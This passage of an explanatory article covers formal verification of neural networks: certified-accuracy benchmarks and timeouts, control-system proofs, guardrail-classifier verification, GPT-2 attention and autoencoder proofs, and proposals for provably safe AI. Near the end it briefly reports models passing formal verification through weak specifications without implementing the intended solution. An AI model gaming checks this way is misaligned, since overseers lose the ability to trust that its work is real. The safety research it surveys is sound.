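Kaulen's test of certified image classifiers, described earlier, shows how much timeouts can matter. Ladner and colleagues don't state how its figures treat timeouts, but since certified accuracy counts only proven images, a timeout should count as uncertified. Robust accuracy could then be as high as certified accuracy plus the timeout rate:

| Dataset and ε | Normal network | Wide network |
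|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49% to 36.83% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81% to 30.17% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The ranges overlap in every row, so we can't tell which network in any pair is more robust. In the first row, if the same share of timeouts is robust for both networks, the wide network is more robust when that share is above about 74%, and the other network is more robust when it is below. In the MNIST experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, 58% to 86% of the undecided images turned out to be robust, so either network could be the more robust one.

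Kaulen turned some of these queries into a competition benchmark, Challenging Certified Training. For each of the six networks, the benchmark has two queries that α,β-CROWN solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the 60 queries, compared with 5% of the original 60,000.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
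|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3% |

The best result, 63.3%, comes from a sample weighted towards hard queries, so it does not measure the share of ordinary test images that a verifier can settle. The competition also allows at most six hours per benchmark, or an average of six minutes for each of these queries, whereas Kaulen allowed almost 17 minutes.

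SuperSimple, which relies on a basic attack, and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples. If they found the same 11, then every query that α,β-CROWN settled and the basic attack did not was robust. This suggests that most of the timeouts are robust images too, which would favour the wide network. The evidence is weak, though, because the queries that no verifier can settle may differ from the others.

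Longer time limits would settle more images but take much more computing time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 208 hours and identified the same networks as the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. They therefore recommend developing training methods whose networks can be verified quickly. They also warn that a short limit may favour smaller networks, which would matter in a comparison like the one between the normal and wide networks.

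### What an exact score covers

An exact score applies only to the chosen distance. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes increased the attack's average ℓ∞ distance 3.5 times over all 90 cases, but increased its average ℓ1 distance by only 8%, from 7.55 to 8.19. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) likewise reports that an ℓ∞ defence was highly susceptible both to changes measured by Euclidean length and to changes measured by the number of changed pixels. Tjeng and colleagues regard it as an open problem to define a set of changes that matches what people see as similar images.

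The score also covers only the test images. A certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 images estimates the certified accuracy on new images from the same source to within about 0.9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Results could be quite different for photographs from a different camera.

Comparing networks by certified accuracy favours those trained to be easy to verify. An adversarially trained network may be just as robust, but its certified accuracy will be low if the verifier times out on most of its images. Tjeng and colleagues found that even on small digit classifiers, if the networks had not been trained for the best incomplete method, the lower bound it could prove was less than half the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example.

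For image classifiers too large to verify, researchers rely on attack suites such as AutoAttack. A large model's accuracy under attack may be well above a small network's certified accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the large model is more robust, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound. It would be fairer to run the same attacks on both models and report certified accuracy separately. Even then, the attacks may miss more counterexamples on one model than on the other.

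## What proofs of local properties contribute to AI safety

For an image classifier, robustness within ε is a proxy for correct answers on real photographs. In a control system, a property of a few measurements can be the safety requirement itself. Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, which an aviation authority could reasonably ask for. But the proof covers only the advice at one moment. Whether the two aircraft avoid each other also depends on how the pilots respond and how the intruder moves, which the query doesn't include.

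In 2023, Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European aviation regulator, studied formal methods for a network that predicts the remaining life of a component. One requirement for such a network could be that more wear never raises the predicted life. Proving this would rule out one kind of absurd answer, but it would not show that the predictions are accurate, since a network that always predicts 1,000 hours would also satisfy the requirement.

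### From the network to the car

A proof about a whole system has to combine a property of the network with a model of everything around it. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, works through a small example in which a car must stay on a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25, and a neural network uses the last two readings to adjust the car's sideways velocity.

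Let p be the previous position, q the current one and c the network's adjustment. If the wind stays the same, the car next moves as far as it did last time, plus c, so it ends up at

q + (q − p) + c = 2q − p + c.

A change in the wind adds at most 1, and the road ends 3 metres from the centre, so 2q − p + c has to stay between −2 and 2. The network receives readings instead of positions, and the sensor errors change 2q − p by at most 0.75. It is therefore enough to prove that

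|2·(current reading) − (previous reading) + c| < 1.25

for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25. This query has only two inputs, and Marabou can settle it for the three-layer network in the example. A separate proof in Agda, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, shows by induction that a car with such a controller stays on the road after any number of steps.

The two proofs have to refer to the same quantities. The program rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres onto the range 0 to 1 before the network receives it, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If this conversion is wrong, the car can leave the road even though both proofs are correct. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the rescaled numbers with proofs about the physical quantities. In their specification language, Vehicle, the user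 writes the property once, in metres, and a compiler turns it into a training objective, queries for Marabou and code for Agda. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a 2025 paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, makes the broader case for such languages.

The guarantee still depends on the model. If the wind changes by 1.5 in one step, the sensor fails or the tyres slip, the theorem no longer applies.

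### Proofs over many time steps

For more complicated systems, one can chain the network and the model of the system over several steps. Akinwande and colleagues compute each new state from the old state x as

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + disturbance)·δ,

where F describes how the system moves by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B describes how that output acts on the system, and δ is the length of a time step. They call the system safe if every starting state leads to a goal within T steps and no path enters an unsafe region at any step.

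A proof of this kind covers T steps and a stated range of disturbances, and it checks the state only once per step. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second moves 10 metres in a 0.1-second step, so it could pass through a thin unsafe region between two checks. Akinwande and colleagues write that the best current solvers can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

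A proof can cover any number of steps if it uses a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state in the region where V is at most c, except the target itself, a system that starts in the region never leaves it and approaches the target. The verifier only has to check one step, for all states in the region. The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark requires proofs of this kind for a drone controller.

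Suppose a controller halves the car's distance x from the centre line in each step. Then V = |x| always falls, which proves that the car approaches the centre. If an unmodelled wind adds 0.1 in each step, the next position is 0.5x + 0.1, and the car settles at 0.2 instead. The proof is still correct, but it assumes there is no wind.

### Verifying one component of an AI system

Deployed language models are far too large for complete verifiers, so the case for exact proofs in advanced AI begins with smaller components. One candidate is the guardrail classifier, which screens a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, shows only that the attempted attacks failed. They trained three guardrail classifiers, based on the language models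 BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and computed exact verdicts for the last step of each.

In that last step, the classifier takes a vector that the transformer has computed from the prompt, forms a weighted sum and applies the logistic function to get a score between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts known to be harmful through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting vectors. One can find the lowest score in a box without search, by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller. In every configuration they tried, the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through.

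A box can contain a point with a low score even if the classifier blocks every harmful prompt. For example, with the weights 2 and −1, two harmful prompts with the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4) both have a weighted sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The box around them also contains (1, 4), which has a score of only 0.12, but perhaps no prompt produces that vector. Kezins and colleagues can't turn their counterexamples back into text to check whether any prompt produces them.

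They reply, correctly, that the holes are real, because some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070. But running the classifier on those prompts is enough to find them, and any box that contains one must get the verdict "violated". A "holds" verdict would have been more informative. Even then, for the Llama-based classifier, a single box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of the harmful prompts in a separate test set.

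Exact verification can also help indirectly, by showing how well faster tests work. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex this way and found that the counterexamples from a strong attack were, on average, almost as close to the original input as the nearest one. However, their networks were tiny digit classifiers, and the gap may be much larger for a language model.

### Harm has no formula

Kezins and colleagues also state the most basic objection to proofs about language models, that harmful behaviour has no natural definition over text. Nobody can describe "instructions for growing a pathogen" by inequalities, the way an engineer can describe "intruder straight ahead" by a range of angles and distances. They define harm by examples instead, but the definition then covers only what the examples cover. Their data consists of toxic language, so their boxes don't cover requests about weapons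 or self-harm.

Even a simple-looking property such as "the answer stays the same if the user rephrases the question" is hard to write down formally. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, each network classifies a sentence from its embedding, a list of numbers computed by another model, and each query covers all the embeddings in a box. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled every query. However, a counterexample may not match the embedding of any sentence, and a proof covers a rephrased sentence only if its embedding lies in the box.

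There are too many possible sentences to check individually. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) estimates that there are about 10^90 possible 20-token sequences for a vocabulary the size of BERT's. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every sequence in the worst case. Practical verification therefore needs structured sets of inputs, such as all the sentences that a simple grammar allows.

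Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build such a set from synonyms by taking, for each word, the smallest convex set that contains its synonyms' embeddings. A ten-word sentence with five options per word has almost ten million variants, and one proof would cover them all. The set also includes points between the embeddings, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text. It excludes sentences with a different word order.

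### Proofs about GPT-2

The transformers in the competition have fewer than 100,000 parameters, whereas the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million. Researchers have begun to apply verification methods to GPT-2, but these methods are incomplete.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether GPT-2 still predicts the same next token when every number in the embedded prompt can change by up to 0.002. Their method replaces the model with a linear approximation around the prompt and adds an allowance for the error. It certified that the predicted token remains more likely than the rest of the top 20 tokens for 45 of 50 prompts, and more likely than the rest of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 prompts.

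Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from sampled points and double the estimate to be safe, so these certificates are not strictly proofs. Attacks found no counterexample when the safety factor was two, but overturned two certificates when it was smaller. A provable allowance for this error exists, but on a small synthetic transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, which would make most certificates impossible.

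The certified region is also tiny. It allows changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the only text it contains is the original prompt. Someone who can only type prompts can't reach any other point in it.

The results for GPT-2's first layer are more useful, and they don't need the sampled estimate. Attention heads compute how strongly each token draws on the others, and earlier research had identified two heads in this layer as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues proved that one of them keeps its focus on the same token in all 60 test sentences when the inputs change by up to 0.0005. They could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Ordinary inspection had already favoured the first head, by 60 sentences to 36, but it didn't show how fragile the second was.

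Ladner and Althoff verify a tool that people use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into features with readable labels, such as "pathogen". A safety auditor might block a request when that feature is active, so it matters whether the autoencoder represents the state faithfully. For a set of internal states h, the property is

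|h − autoencoder(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate.

Attacks give a lower bound on δ, and an incomplete verifier gives an upper bound. Both bounds rose in GPT-2's later layers, so loose bounds alone can't explain the poor fit. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a method that takes verification into account, the proven upper bound fell by about 90%. Still, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to remain among the strongest. GPT-2 itself is part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences.

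These proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set for each layer from sampled sentences. They propose linking the layers by compositional verification, checking that each block's outputs lie in the set assumed for the next block. At layer 6, their sets were about five times too small for this check to succeed.

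Ladner and Althoff regard the extension to other models as mainly an engineering task, and they have verified individual components of Llama 3.2 1B. Kezins and colleagues are more pessimistic because approximation errors build up with depth. So far, the attention results by Zhang and colleagues support the more pessimistic view. In GPT-2's first layer, the share of cases they certified was only 2.5 percentage points below the share that survived attacks. The gap was 30 points in the second layer and 50 in the second layer of a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, even though they allowed smaller changes there.

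*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make a proof possible. For a task involving quotation marks, it replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-scale model with a small program that a solver can check. The proof covers 1,280 fixed prompts and, according to the paper, doesn't verify the unmodified GPT-2.

### Agents and verified code

Safety is harder still to prove for an AI agent that browses the web, writes messages and runs programs. The definition of safety by Akinwande and colleagues requires a formula for the environment and a limited range of disturbances. Nobody has such a formula for the internet or for the people an agent writes to. A proof about each answer wouldn't be enough either, because an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

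In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Max Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by not deploying the most powerful networks. He would instead use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms as ordinary programs. A person writes a formal specification, the AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker confirms the proof. According to Tegmark, the checker needs only 300 lines of Python, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the code it writes.

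He reports that AI systems succeeded at this task in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the program already existed and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) also considers language models well suited to writing proofs, because their mistakes do no damage when a checker rejects every incorrect proof.

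The checker can't verify that the specification itself is right, though. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In practice, weak specifications let models pass formal verification more often without implementing the intended solution, according to a finding by Tan cited in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026).

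Tegmark also relies on the conjecture that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. Even if he is right, a program that recognises cats would still need a specification of "cat", and the lack of one is a reason to use a neural network. His proposal is more convincing for software with clear requirements, such as the messaging app Signal, which his group is working to verify. Verified code could also limit what an agent does without any proof about its network, for example by refusing every payment above 100 euros, although it would still allow a fraudulent payment of 99 euros.
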